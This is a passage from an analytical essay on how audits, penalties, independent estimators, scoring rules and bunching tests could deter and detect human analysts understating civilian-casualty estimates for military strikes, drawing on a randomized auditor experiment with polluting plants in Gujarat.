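| 6 | 6 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 9 | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 11 | 37% | 73% |

A fixed audit rate that deters shading early in the mission can therefore be too low later. If headquarters can audit only 20 per cent of strikes and its audits detect shading half the time, the penalty has to rise from 60 points to 90 and then 110.

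A penalty deducted from the budget adjusts automatically to *v*, the value of a unit of budget. Suppose headquarters deducts *n* units for every hidden unit it finds. Hiding one unit brings a gain of *v* and an expected loss of *qdnv*, so *v* cancels and *n* has to be at least 1 ÷ (*qd*). If 20 per cent of reports are audited and audits always detect shading, the deduction is 5 units for each one hidden. If audits detect half of it, the deduction is 10. A mission with a budget of 6 cannot cover a deduction of 10, so part of the penalty would have to fall on the military unit's next mission, where it might deprive other soldiers of support.

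The model depends on somebody weighing gains against penalties. An officer who believes a launcher is about to hit a town may accept any penalty to destroy it. The commander may also get the benefit while the analyst takes the blame. Because an auditor can mistake an honest error for a lie, heavy penalties would push careful analysts to overestimate, which would block strikes the order was meant to allow.

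### Separate estimators and random audits

No field trial of these remedies on military estimates appears to be public. The best evidence comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors, and some auditors charged less than the cost of taking the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For half of them, chosen at random, they changed four things:

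- They assigned an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace him.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20 per cent of readings without warning.
- From the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the limits. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the change. The plants also cut their pollution, mostly at the dirtiest sites. A unit that could no longer obtain low estimates might similarly switch to smaller warheads.

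Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much the audits or the separate payment contributed on their own. They found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were fairly likely.

In the shading model, using a separate estimator reduces *v* to nearly zero for the person who writes the number, but leaves shared error unchanged.

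Random audits work less well on a short mission. If each strike has a 20 per cent chance of being audited by headquarters, an analyst who shades one estimate has an 80 per cent chance of escaping an audit, and one who shades six has a 26 per cent chance of escaping on all six. The Gujarat agency could also return to the same chimney a couple of weeks later, but nobody can repeat a strike. A military auditor would have to make a new estimate from data saved before the strike, preferably without knowing the first estimate or the result.

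### Scoring estimates against outcomes

Headquarters could instead score analysts by how close their estimates came to the actual deaths, but if the penalty is the size of the miss, analysts score better by always reporting zero than by reporting honestly. Each strike in the valley has a 61 per cent chance of killing nobody. An analyst who always reports zero has an average penalty of 0.5, while one who honestly reports 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.61.

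Squaring the miss corrects this, because large misses are then penalized more heavily and the report with the lowest average penalty is the true mean. But an analyst who also gains from a low estimate still benefits from shading it a little. Lowering the report by *s* adds *s*² to the average squared miss, which is tiny when *s* is small, while the gain grows in direct proportion to *s*. If a unit of budget is worth *v* points and the penalty is *k* points per unit of squared miss, the analyst gains most by lowering the report by *v* ÷ (2*k*). With *k* at 30, that is 0.1 when a unit of budget is worth 6 points and 0.18 when it is worth 11. Scoring therefore works best for analysts who have nothing to gain from the strike.

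Comparing deaths with estimates is also a slow way to detect a biased analyst. Suppose headquarters investigates whenever twelve strikes with a combined estimate of 6 deaths kill 11 people or more. Unbiased estimates would trigger an investigation about 4 per cent of the time. If every estimate were half what it should be, the test would still miss the problem in about 35 per cent of missions. These figures assume that all the deaths are counted. If investigators found only half the dead, estimates that were half what they should be would look accurate.

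### Looking for estimates just under a limit

Under the old system in Gujarat, 73 per cent of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, compared with 19 per cent of independent readings. The auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit, but the independent agency found 59 per cent. Many auditors had apparently chosen a number that would pass without attracting attention.

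Investigators could run the same test on strikes. If the valley's order also had a limit of 1 for each strike, they would look for unrounded estimates clustering between 0.75 and 1. Without such a limit, they would look for estimates that fell just within the remaining balance.

Bunching alone does not prove shading, because a planner may have chosen a smaller bomb to bring a strike under the limit, as the limit is meant to encourage. Independent estimates of the same strikes should also bunch if the planner really reduced the harm, but should spread out above the limit if someone only changed the number. The optimizer's curse could also produce a gap between the two sets of estimates, so this test can show that the planner's estimates are biased, but not whether anyone intended it.

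Headquarters could detect only gross distortion from twelve strikes. Even under the new system in Gujarat, 39 per cent of auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of independent ones. A test that wrongly flagged honest analysts less than 5 per cent of the time would require at least five of the twelve estimates to fall just under the limit, and it would catch a distortion as large as Gujarat's only about half the time. To detect anything subtler, headquarters would have to keep the unrounded figures and combine estimates from many missions.
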